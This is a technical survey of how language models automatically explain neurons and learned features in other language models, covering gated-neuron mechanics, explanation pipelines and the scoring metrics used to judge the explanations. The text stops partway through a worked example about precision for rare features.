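# Accuracy and coverage in automated explanations of language model neurons

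## What a neuron reads and what it writes

Automated interpretability uses one language model, the explainer, to describe the inner parts of another, the subject model. The explainer receives evidence about one small part of the subject model, for example the passages that activate it most strongly. It then writes a short, plain-language explanation of when the part activates, what it does to the output, or both. Researchers score the explanation by checking predictions drawn from it against the subject model's real behaviour.

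The main reason to automate this work is its volume. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) reports that graduate students took 8.5 minutes per unit on average to look for patterns in the words most closely tied to single units of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 such units, so a full pass by hand would take about 5,200 hours. But a high average score for automated explanations can mean either that the explanations are good or that they cover only the parts that are easy to explain. Telling these apart requires a second figure, coverage, which is the share of the parts, or of the model's behaviour, that the explanations account for.

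### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. The model looks up a vector for each token (in the smallest GPT-2, a list of 768 numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, so that after layer ℓ the vector is

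h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ)

where h_0 is the vector the model started from. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat its additive form as central to the whole enterprise, since it makes each component's contribution a separate term in a sum. The model also rescales the vector before each block, a step called layer normalisation, which most published formulas leave out.

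### The neuron

An MLP block consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron is one hidden unit of the block and has a single number, its activation, at every token. In GPT-2's design, each neuron has two weight vectors, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls its key and its value. The key determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the value is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream.

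Most newer models use gated neurons, which have three vectors. Write x for the normalised residual stream at the current token, g for the gate vector, u for the other input vector and w for the output vector. The activation is

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. A dot product such as g·x is large when the two vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they are opposed. SiLU is the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth curve that stays close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Training fixes g, u and w; only x and a vary from token to token. Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo have neurons of this form, and Gemma's differ only in using a similar curve, GELU. In the jargon of the field a neuron "reads" through g and u and "writes" w, which is shorthand for two dot products and an addition.

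In older designs with a simple cut-off at zero, the activation was never negative. A gated neuron's can be, because u·x can take either sign:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation a | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | adds 5.72w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | subtracts 5.72w |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | subtracts 0.54w |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | adds 0.54w |

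One neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions, and different kinds of text may cause each push. When g·x is large and positive, a is close to (g·x)(u·x), which equals ¼[((u+g)·x)² − ((u−g)·x)²]. So x must lie along u + g for a strongly positive activation and along g − u for a strongly negative one, and these directions are usually unrelated. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, therefore count each gated neuron as two features, one writing +w and one writing −w. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in a Qwen model exert most of their downstream influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

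Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again". In 67.7% of cases, its gate input is positive and its other input is negative, so the neuron pushes against "again". On the strongest of these activations, the next token is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". When both inputs are negative, the signs cancel and the neuron pushes towards "again", often on the word "once". This combination makes up 17.34% of cases and is the only one of the four in which the text has an obvious connection with "again". But its activations are fairly weak, so a list of the neuron's largest activations in either direction would miss it.

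### From the output vector to tokens

The meaning of an output vector "pointing towards" a token depends on the last step of the model's computation. After the final layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

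Because multiplication by U is linear, each neuron's contribution to the logits can be computed separately. A neuron in the last layer adds a·w to the residual stream and therefore, ignoring normalisation, adds a·(wU) to the logits. The product wU, called the neuron's vocabulary projection, depends only on the weights. Geva and colleagues call its entries static scores and the activation a dynamic coefficient. The projection gives a fixed ranking of the tokens, and the activation determines the size and sign of the neuron's effect on the logits.

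Take a toy model whose residual stream has three numbers and whose vocabulary has four tokens, and a neuron with w = (1, 2, −1):

| Token | Its column of U | Entry in wU | Logit change at a = 0.5 | Logit change at a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| again | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| once | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| door | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| later | (0, −1, 1) | −3 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

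If all four tokens start at 25%, an activation of 0.5 raises "again" to 61% and lowers "later" to 3%. An activation of −0.5 lowers "again" to 4% and raises "later" to 71%. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe the highest entries of the projection as the tokens a neuron promotes and the lowest as those it suppresses. For a gated neuron, this is true when the activation is positive, but a negative activation suppresses the highest entries and promotes the lowest.

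Real projections are much less tidy than the toy example. Some of the GPT-2 vectors that Geva and colleagues examined have a clear theme, such as "drinks, coffee, tea, soda" or "which, whose, whom". In a sample of ten vectors per layer, their annotators could fit 37% of the top-scoring tokens into some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors. The projections therefore carry information, but most of the top tokens fit no pattern the annotators could name. Because the results are so uneven, researchers are tempted to keep only the features with a clear link to particular tokens.

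### Why early layers are harder

For a neuron in the last layer, only normalisation comes between w and the logits. For a neuron in layer 3 of 32, the residual stream still carries a·w to the end, so the projection still describes the neuron's direct effect. But the attention and MLP blocks of the 29 later layers also take a·w as part of their input, and what they add in response may favour quite different tokens. If the neuron mainly supplies later neurons with an intermediate result, its vocabulary projection may look like noise even though the neuron is very important.

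The best measurements of this mismatch come from the logit lens, which applies U to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer instead of to one neuron's output vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) puts the lens's bias at around 4 to 5 bits for most layers (one bit is a factor of two in probability) and traces part of the problem to a drift in how successive layers represent information. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) also treats the logit lens's top tokens for early layers as hard to trust. The earliest usable layer depends on the model. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers 18 and 22 of a Llama model because the residual stream there lines up best with U, but they were willing to project weights from layer 4 of Gemma, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens.

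Researchers have built corrections such as the tuned lens, which learns a separate linear adjustment for each layer and applies it before U. The Jacobian lens, which Barez and colleagues also describe, estimates how a small change at one layer alters the final residual stream, averaged over many prompts, and applies U to the result. Its output is still noisy in early layers. Corrections also do not always recover the missing tokens. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when added to its residual stream. In the model where the tuned lens helped most, the share of top projected tokens that matched any correct answer rose from 3.4% to 5.3%. Function vectors are not neurons, but they show that a direction can reliably change the output even when its projection contains almost no relevant tokens.

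### Polysemanticity and learned features

Many neurons are also hard to describe in a sentence because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron activates on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons and nearly perpendicular to the others. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Tigges and colleagues point out that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on what one accepts as a single concept.

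If concepts lie along directions, researchers can try to find those directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much smaller network trained on the subject model's activations. It takes an activation vector h from the residual stream or an MLP block and computes a long list of numbers z = ReLU(W_in h + b), where ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. It then rebuilds h as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, h ≈ Dz. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of z. The penalty drives most entries of z to zero, so only a few are active on any one token. Each entry of z is a learned feature. Its row of W_in acts as a neuron's input vector and its column of D as the output vector, so vocabulary projection works on it in the same way. Because ReLU keeps the feature's activation from being negative, the problem with signs does not arise.

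A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector that the model has already computed. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) explores transcoders, which instead imitate the computation of an MLP block. A transcoder takes the block's input and predicts its output through a wider layer in which few units are active at a time. Its features therefore stand in directly for the block's neurons, and each feature reads from the input and writes to the output.

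Both kinds of dictionary are approximations, and Barez and colleagues advise treating their features as one workable decomposition among several, because others may reconstruct the activations equally well. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features in late layers match single neurons, and researchers still dispute whether transcoder features or neurons are easier to explain. The word "feature" on its own means any single unit, whether a neuron or a learned unit, that somebody sets out to explain.

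### Two questions about one feature

What activates a feature depends on g and u, or on a row of W_in, and on the texts that produce a suitable x, while its effect on the output depends on w and everything downstream of it. The architecture doesn't require what a neuron reads and what it writes to match, and the weights suggest that they often differ. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared input and output vectors in 12 models. In Llama-3.2-3B, which they take as representative, only about a quarter of neurons write in a direction close to one they read (absolute cosine similarity above 0.5), though the share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11. These figures somewhat overstate the separation because, as Gerstner and Schütze caution, nearly perpendicular vectors can still represent related concepts.

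One neuron near the end of OLMo-7B, for example, has input vectors that respond when the model's current prediction favors words like "today" and "nowadays" but does not yet favor "these". Its output vector makes "these" more likely, presumably because "these days" would fit. Someone who studied only the passages that activate the neuron might describe it as "statements about the present time", while someone who looked only at its vocabulary projection might write "promotes the word *these*". Both explanations would be correct, but knowing one would not be enough to work out the other.

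## How a model writes an explanation of a neuron

A model's explanation of a neuron depends on the evidence in its prompt. If the prompt contains only activating passages, the explainer can describe the text that activates the neuron but has to guess at the neuron's effect on the output. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), the study that most later work builds on, has this limit. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

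### The original procedure

Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token, which gave 3.84 million values per neuron. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest single activations, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023). Those five excerpts contain 320 tokens, or one in every 12,000 the model processed.

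Some experiments supported this narrow choice. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that strongly activating examples led to better explanations than random ones. Neurons are inactive on most text, so a few random excerpts may include nothing the neuron responds to. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the OpenAI data, reports that more excerpts barely raised the scores and that weaker activations lowered them.

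Neuron 131 in layer 5, which the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) uses as an illustration, shows the remaining steps. One of its passages describes instructions to Moses about preserving some books and ends with the reference "(Testament of Moses 1:16–17)". To prepare a passage for the explainer, Bills and colleagues rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10 and wrote one token per line, followed by its activation. With invented numbers and simplified tokens, part of that reference would look like this:

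| Token | Activation |
|---|---|
| ( | 2 |
| Testament | 6 |
| of | 5 |
| Moses | 8 |
| 1 | 9 |

GPT-4 received the neuron's five excerpts in this form, along with instructions and a few examples of activation lists paired with good explanations. Its explanation was that the neuron activates on citations.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's shorter summary under the same title, also describes a revision step. GPT-4 proposes counterexamples to its explanation, the researchers run them through GPT-2, and GPT-4 revises the explanation using the real activations. Revision raised the scores, and it is the only step that gives the explainer evidence from text written to test its explanation.

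The vast majority of the explanations still scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Explanations of what activates a neuron also leave out what the neuron does next. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help the model count sentences.

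### Simpler prompts

The list of tokens and numbers takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text, and it is hard to read because it breaks up every sentence. Lee and colleagues compared it with four simpler formats, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as explainers. Each score below is the correlation between a neuron's real activations and those a model predicted from the explanation, averaged over randomly chosen neurons.

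| Format | Evidence in the prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | every token with its activation | 2,338 | 0.096 | 0.121 |
| Summary | plain text, then a list of the strongest tokens | 959 | 0.125 | 0.124 |
| Highlight | text with brackets around the strongest tokens | 886 | 0.113 | 0.124 |
| Highlight and summary | brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
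| Highlight, summary and values | brackets, and a list with activations | 1,360 | 0.109 | 0.122 |

With GPT-3.5, the summary format raised the average score by about 30%. Five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation, also rated its explanations higher, at an average of 4.3 out of 5 against 3.5 for the original format. With GPT-4, the differences were not statistically significant. The better formats therefore mostly helped the weaker model use the evidence, although they save tokens with any model.

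Lee and colleagues also tested neurons chosen because GPT-4 had already explained them well with the original prompt, scoring above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. GPT-4 did best with that prompt on these neurons, but the advantage disappeared on randomly chosen ones.

Most later pipelines mark the activating tokens inside ordinary text. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source tools, puts double angle brackets around them. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses double curly braces, and reports that explanations from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored higher with these marks than with the original lists. But unless the prompt also gives the activation values, the explainer can't distinguish the strongest token in a passage from one that only just passed the threshold for marking, so it has little basis for an explanation such as "responds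 weakly to any city and strongly to capitals".

More guidance didn't help GPT-4o-mini either. Choi and colleagues found that one worked example in the prompt gave better scores than several, and that asking for reasoning steps lowered scores. They suspect that extra examples and reasoning steps both make the sampled explanations less varied, but reduced variety can't explain why extra examples also lowered scores when they sampled only one explanation. One of the prompts on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, also contains few instructions and relies on a stronger model's ability.

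Other changes add new kinds of evidence. In May 2025 Neuronpedia added the tokens with the highest positive logits for the feature to its version of OpenAI's prompt, which gives the explainer some direct evidence about the feature's effect on the model's output. Some published explanations include the explainer's working by mistake, and one on Neuronpedia shows what another prompt contained. That prompt asked for 3 to 20 words and supplied the most activating tokens, the tokens directly after them and the top passages. The activating tokens were mostly "5", followed by words such as "books" and "tasks".

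The list of following tokens can be misleading. In another case on Neuronpedia, the activating tokens were the first words of famous titles, and the explainer's reasoning was that the neuron predicts "of" when given "Importance". But "of" was on the list because it came next in a human-written passage, which is not evidence that the feature's output vector raises the logit of "of".

### Sampling many explanations and keeping the best

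Even with a clear prompt, one attempt can miss the pattern. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, give the example of neuron 8883 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its activating passages include an English notice to shareholders, a Russian answer about data sets, a software bug report and an Italian sentence about black holes. GPT-4o-mini produced these five explanations, which are slightly shortened here:

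| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| specific delimited terms, particularly technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| tokens with specific capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |
| terms related to technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The passages have no common topic, but they contain words with the letters "ab", such as "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and the Russian word for "set", which has the Cyrillic equivalent. Only one of the five attempts clearly identified this pattern. Someone who had seen only the fourth attempt might have concluded that the neuron was impossible to explain.

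Choi and colleagues generated many explanations for each neuron and kept the one that best predicted its activations on passages outside the explainer's prompt. They first searched a large set of chatbot conversations and web text for the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Llama's gated neurons can have activations of either sign, so they kept separate collections for the most positive and most negative activations. For one neuron, the positive passages mention the east coast of the United States and the negative ones mention places in the Pacific Northwest. To make the attempts differ, they drew 10 to 20 passages from the relevant collection for each attempt and changed the worked example in the prompt. Averaged over neurons, the best score rises quickly over the first few attempts and then levels off.

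To reduce the number of attempts, they used distillation, which trains a model to produce directly what a slower process found. They generated 50 explanations for each sign of 2,000 neurons, kept the best of each set and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write explanations like these. The original model would need about 150 attempts to match the fine-tuned model's score with 50. A further round of distillation produced an 8-billion-parameter explainer based on Llama itself, which scored slightly higher.

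Choi and colleagues used the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to explain all 458,752 MLP neurons of the Llama model, with 25 attempts per sign. Generating the explanations cost $15,951 and scoring them $5,174, or about $0.046 per neuron in total. Coverage here means that every neuron has an explanation for each sign, regardless of quality.

Choi and colleagues also compared the automated explanations with human ones. The best of four human annotators, who was one of the paper's authors, described 100 neurons using the same pool of passages. On new passages, the automated explanations averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The annotator could revise an explanation after seeing its score, but made about three attempts per neuron, compared with the model's 25. The scoring model had also been trained on automated explanations, which could have favoured them. When the test was repeated with a scoring model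 without this training, the automated explanations averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34.

A drawback of selecting explanations by score is that it favours whatever the scoring model happens to rate highly. Choi and colleagues warn that their trained scorer may learn links between wording and activations that make no sense to a human reader. The larger limitation is that, however many explanations the method generates, each is based on a selection of the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

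### Weaker activations and several meanings

Choi and colleagues found cases in which a neuron contributed heavily to a behaviour they wanted to understand even though its activation was well below its top values. The explanation of such a neuron may entirely leave out the passages where this happens.

In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues present a method, PRISM, that ranks excerpts of up to 512 tokens by the feature's average activation and draws 1,000 of them, evenly spaced through the top 1%. This sample reaches further down the ranking than a top-five list but leaves out the lower 99%.

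The wider sample also helps with polysemantic features. The kind of text that activates a feature most strongly can fill a top-five list and hide the feature's other meanings. PRISM turns the 1,000 excerpts into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and sorts them into five clusters of similar text. For each cluster, an explainer receives the 20 most activating excerpts, with the strongest tokens in brackets, and describes what they have in common, so each feature gets five explanations.

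To test an explanation, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then measured how often one of these texts activated the feature more than a randomly chosen control text did. An explanation with no relation to the feature would score about 0.5.

| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | One explanation per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 (Bills and colleagues) |
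| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 (Choi and colleagues) |
| GPT-2 Small learned features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.54 (Neuronpedia) |
| Gemma learned features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 (Neuronpedia) |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the results for the best of PRISM's five explanations, chosen after scoring, but each other method had only one attempt. On average, PRISM's explanations are about as good as the older ones for GPT-2 XL and no better elsewhere. The low averages are not due to each explanation covering only one of several meanings, because text that fits a real but minor meaning should still activate the feature more than random text does. A score near 0.5 therefore suggests that many of the five are wrong.

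Two design choices may contribute to this. A feature that is active on only one token has little effect on an average over 512 tokens, so ranking by average activation favours features that stay active through a whole passage. Learned features are meant to be active on few tokens, which may be why PRISM does worst on them. PRISM also makes five clusters however many meanings a feature has. For one Gemma feature, all five explanations concern time and differ only in context. With more clusters, the best explanation improves but the average one gets worse.

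*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) lets the number of meanings vary between neurons. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations from the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and a second prompt splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks a representative of each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each representative in up to five rounds, producing eight versions per round and keeping the one that best predicts the activations. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and two or three in Gemma and Qwen models.

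The rewriting raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer Liu and colleagues tested. But their baseline was the same method without rewriting, so we can't tell from these figures whether several explanations work better than one good one. They also tested only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, and rarely active neurons may behave differently.

Liu and colleagues follow neuron 8893 in layer 5 of the Llama model through every stage, and their example shows how errors can enter. The first of three broad explanations concerned words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", and the other two concerned comments and faulty code. GPT-4o split the three explanations into 16 conditions, which clustering reduced to six. None of the six mentions calculation, so the method dropped the first explanation before testing any of them against the activations.

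One of the six final explanations describes code with odd or missing content inside double curly braces. The pipeline also puts these braces around activating tokens, so the explainer very likely described the notation in its prompt. The rewriting stage polished the sentence but left the error in place.

Liu and colleagues also compare some of their results with explanations written using the method of Choi and colleagues. For neuron 12085 in the same layer, the older method produced one explanation about the names of particular US cities, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope produced three explanations, which cover the token "Rolla", towns known for notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two and is much broader than the older explanation. A longer list of explanations can therefore describe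 one meaning at several levels of detail.

### Explaining a vector without any text

All these methods need a large collection of text and a record of the activations it causes. An alternative is to give the explainer the feature's vector. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes the basic technique, in which a prompt asks for the meaning of a placeholder word and the researchers replace that word's embedding with the vector. The model then processes the vector as it would a word and writes a definition.

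Without training, the results are poor and depend heavily on how the researchers scale the vector. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, therefore trained explainers on learned features of Llama-3.1-8B, with existing explanations from Neuronpedia as the correct answers. For a feature vector v with the Neuronpedia explanation E, training minimises

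−log p(E | v)

which makes the explainer more likely to produce that explanation when it receives that vector. The trained explainer receives the vector and the number of the layer it came from, but no passages.

One study tested several explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. It scored each explanation by its similarity to Neuronpedia's, as rated by a language model, and by the correlation between predicted and real activations.

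| Source of the explanation | Similarity to Neuronpedia's (0–100) | Correlation with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 0.451 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 0.406 |
| Explanation of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 0.364 |
| Neuronpedia's own explanations | 100 | 0.433 |

The Llama model explained its own features better than Qwen did, which Li and colleagues interpret as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. However, much of the advantage may come from the features' vectors already being in the Llama model's format. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 63.9 for similarity when it had to learn from scratch how to convert the smaller model's vectors into its own format. Training the conversion separately beforehand raised the score to 74.1.

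The trained explainer's explanations also predicted activations slightly better than the ones it had learned from. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the Neuronpedia explanations. If explanations of similar features contain different random mistakes, a model trained on thousands of them can learn what they have in common and avoid many of the mistakes.

The explainer will learn errors that the training explanations share. If they all describe the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ignore its weaker activations, for example, the explainer will do the same, and it is given no text that could reveal the omission. The vector may contain information about the feature's effect on the output, but training on descriptions of the input does not teach the explainer to report it. The test is unlikely to expose these faults, because Li and colleagues also used Neuronpedia explanations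 to train the model that predicts activations.

Later methods try to improve the training signal. Before using an explanation for training, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model answer yes or no to whether it fits each of a set of marked activating passages. This can catch an explanation that fits only some of the passages. It would probably miss one that is too broad, such as "English text", which matches every English passage, including those that don't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) rewards explanations according to the subject model's activations, which gives training a source of correction outside the earlier explanations.

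Natural language autoencoders do without feature labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together at Anthropic. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h from the subject model and writes a text, and the reconstructor receives only that text and produces a vector ĥ. Both start as copies of the subject model, and training reduces the squared distance

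‖h − ĥ‖²

between the original vector and the reconstruction. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's learned features, which need labels afterwards, the compressed form here is already English, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out.

This objective rewards a false sentence as much as a true one if the reconstructor can recover the vector from it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the texts contain false claims about the subject model's input, and that these claims don't become less frequent as training continues. The method doesn't carry over mistakes from earlier feature explanations, but it also loses the check that passages provide.

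The verbalizer also describes the subject model's state at one token, which combines the contributions of many features, rather than a neuron's general behaviour. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, nevertheless gave the verbalizer for a Gemma model the vectors of single learned features. Some of the resulting explanations matched the features' top passages, though Lin and Chanin caution that the test was informal and that they don't know why it worked. When they did the reverse and gave ordinary feature explanations to the reconstructor, the vectors it produced almost never resembled the features' own.

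## Scoring an explanation by predicting activations

An explanation of what activates a neuron is also a prediction. The explanation "activates on citations" predicts that the neuron will be active on text that contains citations and inactive on most other text. Researchers test such predictions in several ways, and a score of 0.8 means something different in each.

### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 an explanation and a passage and had it predict the neuron's activation at every token. Researchers call a model in this role a simulator. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the predicted activations p, calculated over all the tokens in the test passages together:

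r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages of the real and predicted activations. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if the explanation doesn't help predict them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves r unchanged. A simulator can therefore overestimate every activation without lowering its score, as long as it gets the pattern right.

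The choice of test passages matters at least as much as the formula. Ten random passages might not activate the feature at all. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the usual remedy, top-and-random sampling, which uses five strongly activating passages that the explainer has not seen and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht report that this gave the OpenAI explanations higher scores than random passages alone did.

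With this mixture, a simulator can also score fairly well without identifying which tokens activate the neuron, by predicting high values throughout the activating passages and low values throughout the others. Chen calculated the score of a predictor given only each passage's average activation. On 400 neurons from the OpenAI data, it averaged 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

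### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute because it requires a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced several scores that require less. They treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate activating passages from non-activating ones. They reason that a learned feature is zero on nearly all text, so predicting its activations is mostly a matter of predicting whether it is active.

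In detection scoring, a language model judge receives the explanation and five passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as the share of passages c for which the judge's answer equals the label y(c), where y(c) = 1 if the feature is active on at least one token of c and y(c) = 0 otherwise. The judge doesn't need to identify which token activates the feature.

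Fuzzing again tests the explanation on individual tokens. Each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those tokens fit the explanation. The marks are on the activating tokens in correct examples and on other tokens, usually chosen at random, in incorrect ones.

Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each passage into vectors, so it needs no judge. The score is the probability that a random activating passage lies closer to the explanation than a random non-activating passage does. This probability is the AUROC, or AUC, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

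Paulo and colleagues estimated what each score would cost with 100 passages per feature. They also had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted passages from the data.

| Score | What it measures | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicted activation of every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | which passages activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
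| Fuzzing | whether marked tokens fit | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | similarity of passage and explanation | about $50 | 0.32 |

The simulation price is based on having access to the simulator's internal probabilities, which providers of the best closed models don't offer. Without them, the simulator has to write out its predictions token by token, which costs $18,700.

The scores agree only in part. Over 800 explanations, simulation scores had a correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing, but only 0.44 with detection and 0.28 with embedding. One explanation that Paulo and colleagues discuss includes the phrase "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could see that a marked "is needed" fitted. It scored 0.43 on detection, because so many sentences contain such a verb that the explanation gives little help in choosing between them. Another explanation,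 about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A judge can easily tell a marked web address from other marked text, but a simulator has to work out which part of the address activates the feature.

### Three explanations of one feature

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, found a neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that an explanation covering every "stop" still scores highly. EleutherAI uses a version of this example, with "don't" and "won't", to distinguish two errors. An explanation that mentions only "stop" is too broad, and one that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow because it omits "won't stop".

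An invented example shows how these errors affect each score. Suppose a collection has 100,000 passages of 64 tokens, and 1,000 of the passages contain the word "stop" once. The feature has an activation of 1 on 100 of these occurrences, 60 after "don't" and 40 after "won't", and is zero everywhere else. Suppose the judge applies every explanation perfectly. Recall is the share of real activations that an explanation predicts, and precision is the share of its predicted activations that are real.

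| | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | "stop" | "stop" after "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Precision on the whole collection | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Correlation on the whole collection | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Correlation, five top and five random passages | 1.00 | usually 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Detection accuracy, random negatives | 100% | 99.5% | 80% |
| Detection accuracy, negatives that contain "stop" | 100% | 50% | 80% |

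On the whole collection, the narrow explanation is far better than the broad one. On a top-and-random test the order is reversed. Only 0.9% of passages contain a "stop" that fails to activate the feature, so the chance that five random passages include one is 1 − 0.991⁵, or about 4%. In the other 96% of tests the broad explanation makes no mistakes, and a single mistake lowers its correlation only to 0.91. (The figure of 0.77 for the narrow explanation assumes that three of the five top passages contain "don't".)

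Fuzzing doesn't solve the problem if the incorrect marks are on random tokens. The broad explanation fits every correctly marked "stop" and almost no randomly marked word, so it again looks nearly perfect.

Narrow explanations score lower on these tests. Paulo and colleagues compared two explanations of a feature related to buffers. The one written from the top-activating passages mentioned only buffers in the ordinary sense and had a detection score of 0.74. The one written from the whole range of activations also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. The broader explanation was better in this case, but a test with random negatives does little to penalize explanations that are too broad.

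### Precision when a feature is rare

Random negatives create a further problem when a test contains as many activating passages as non-activating ones. Suppose that a feature is active in 1% of passages. Using its explanation, a judge accepts 90% of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. On a balanced test the accuracy is (90% + 95%)/2, or 92.5%. On 10,000 passages of natural text, the same judge produces these results:

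| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

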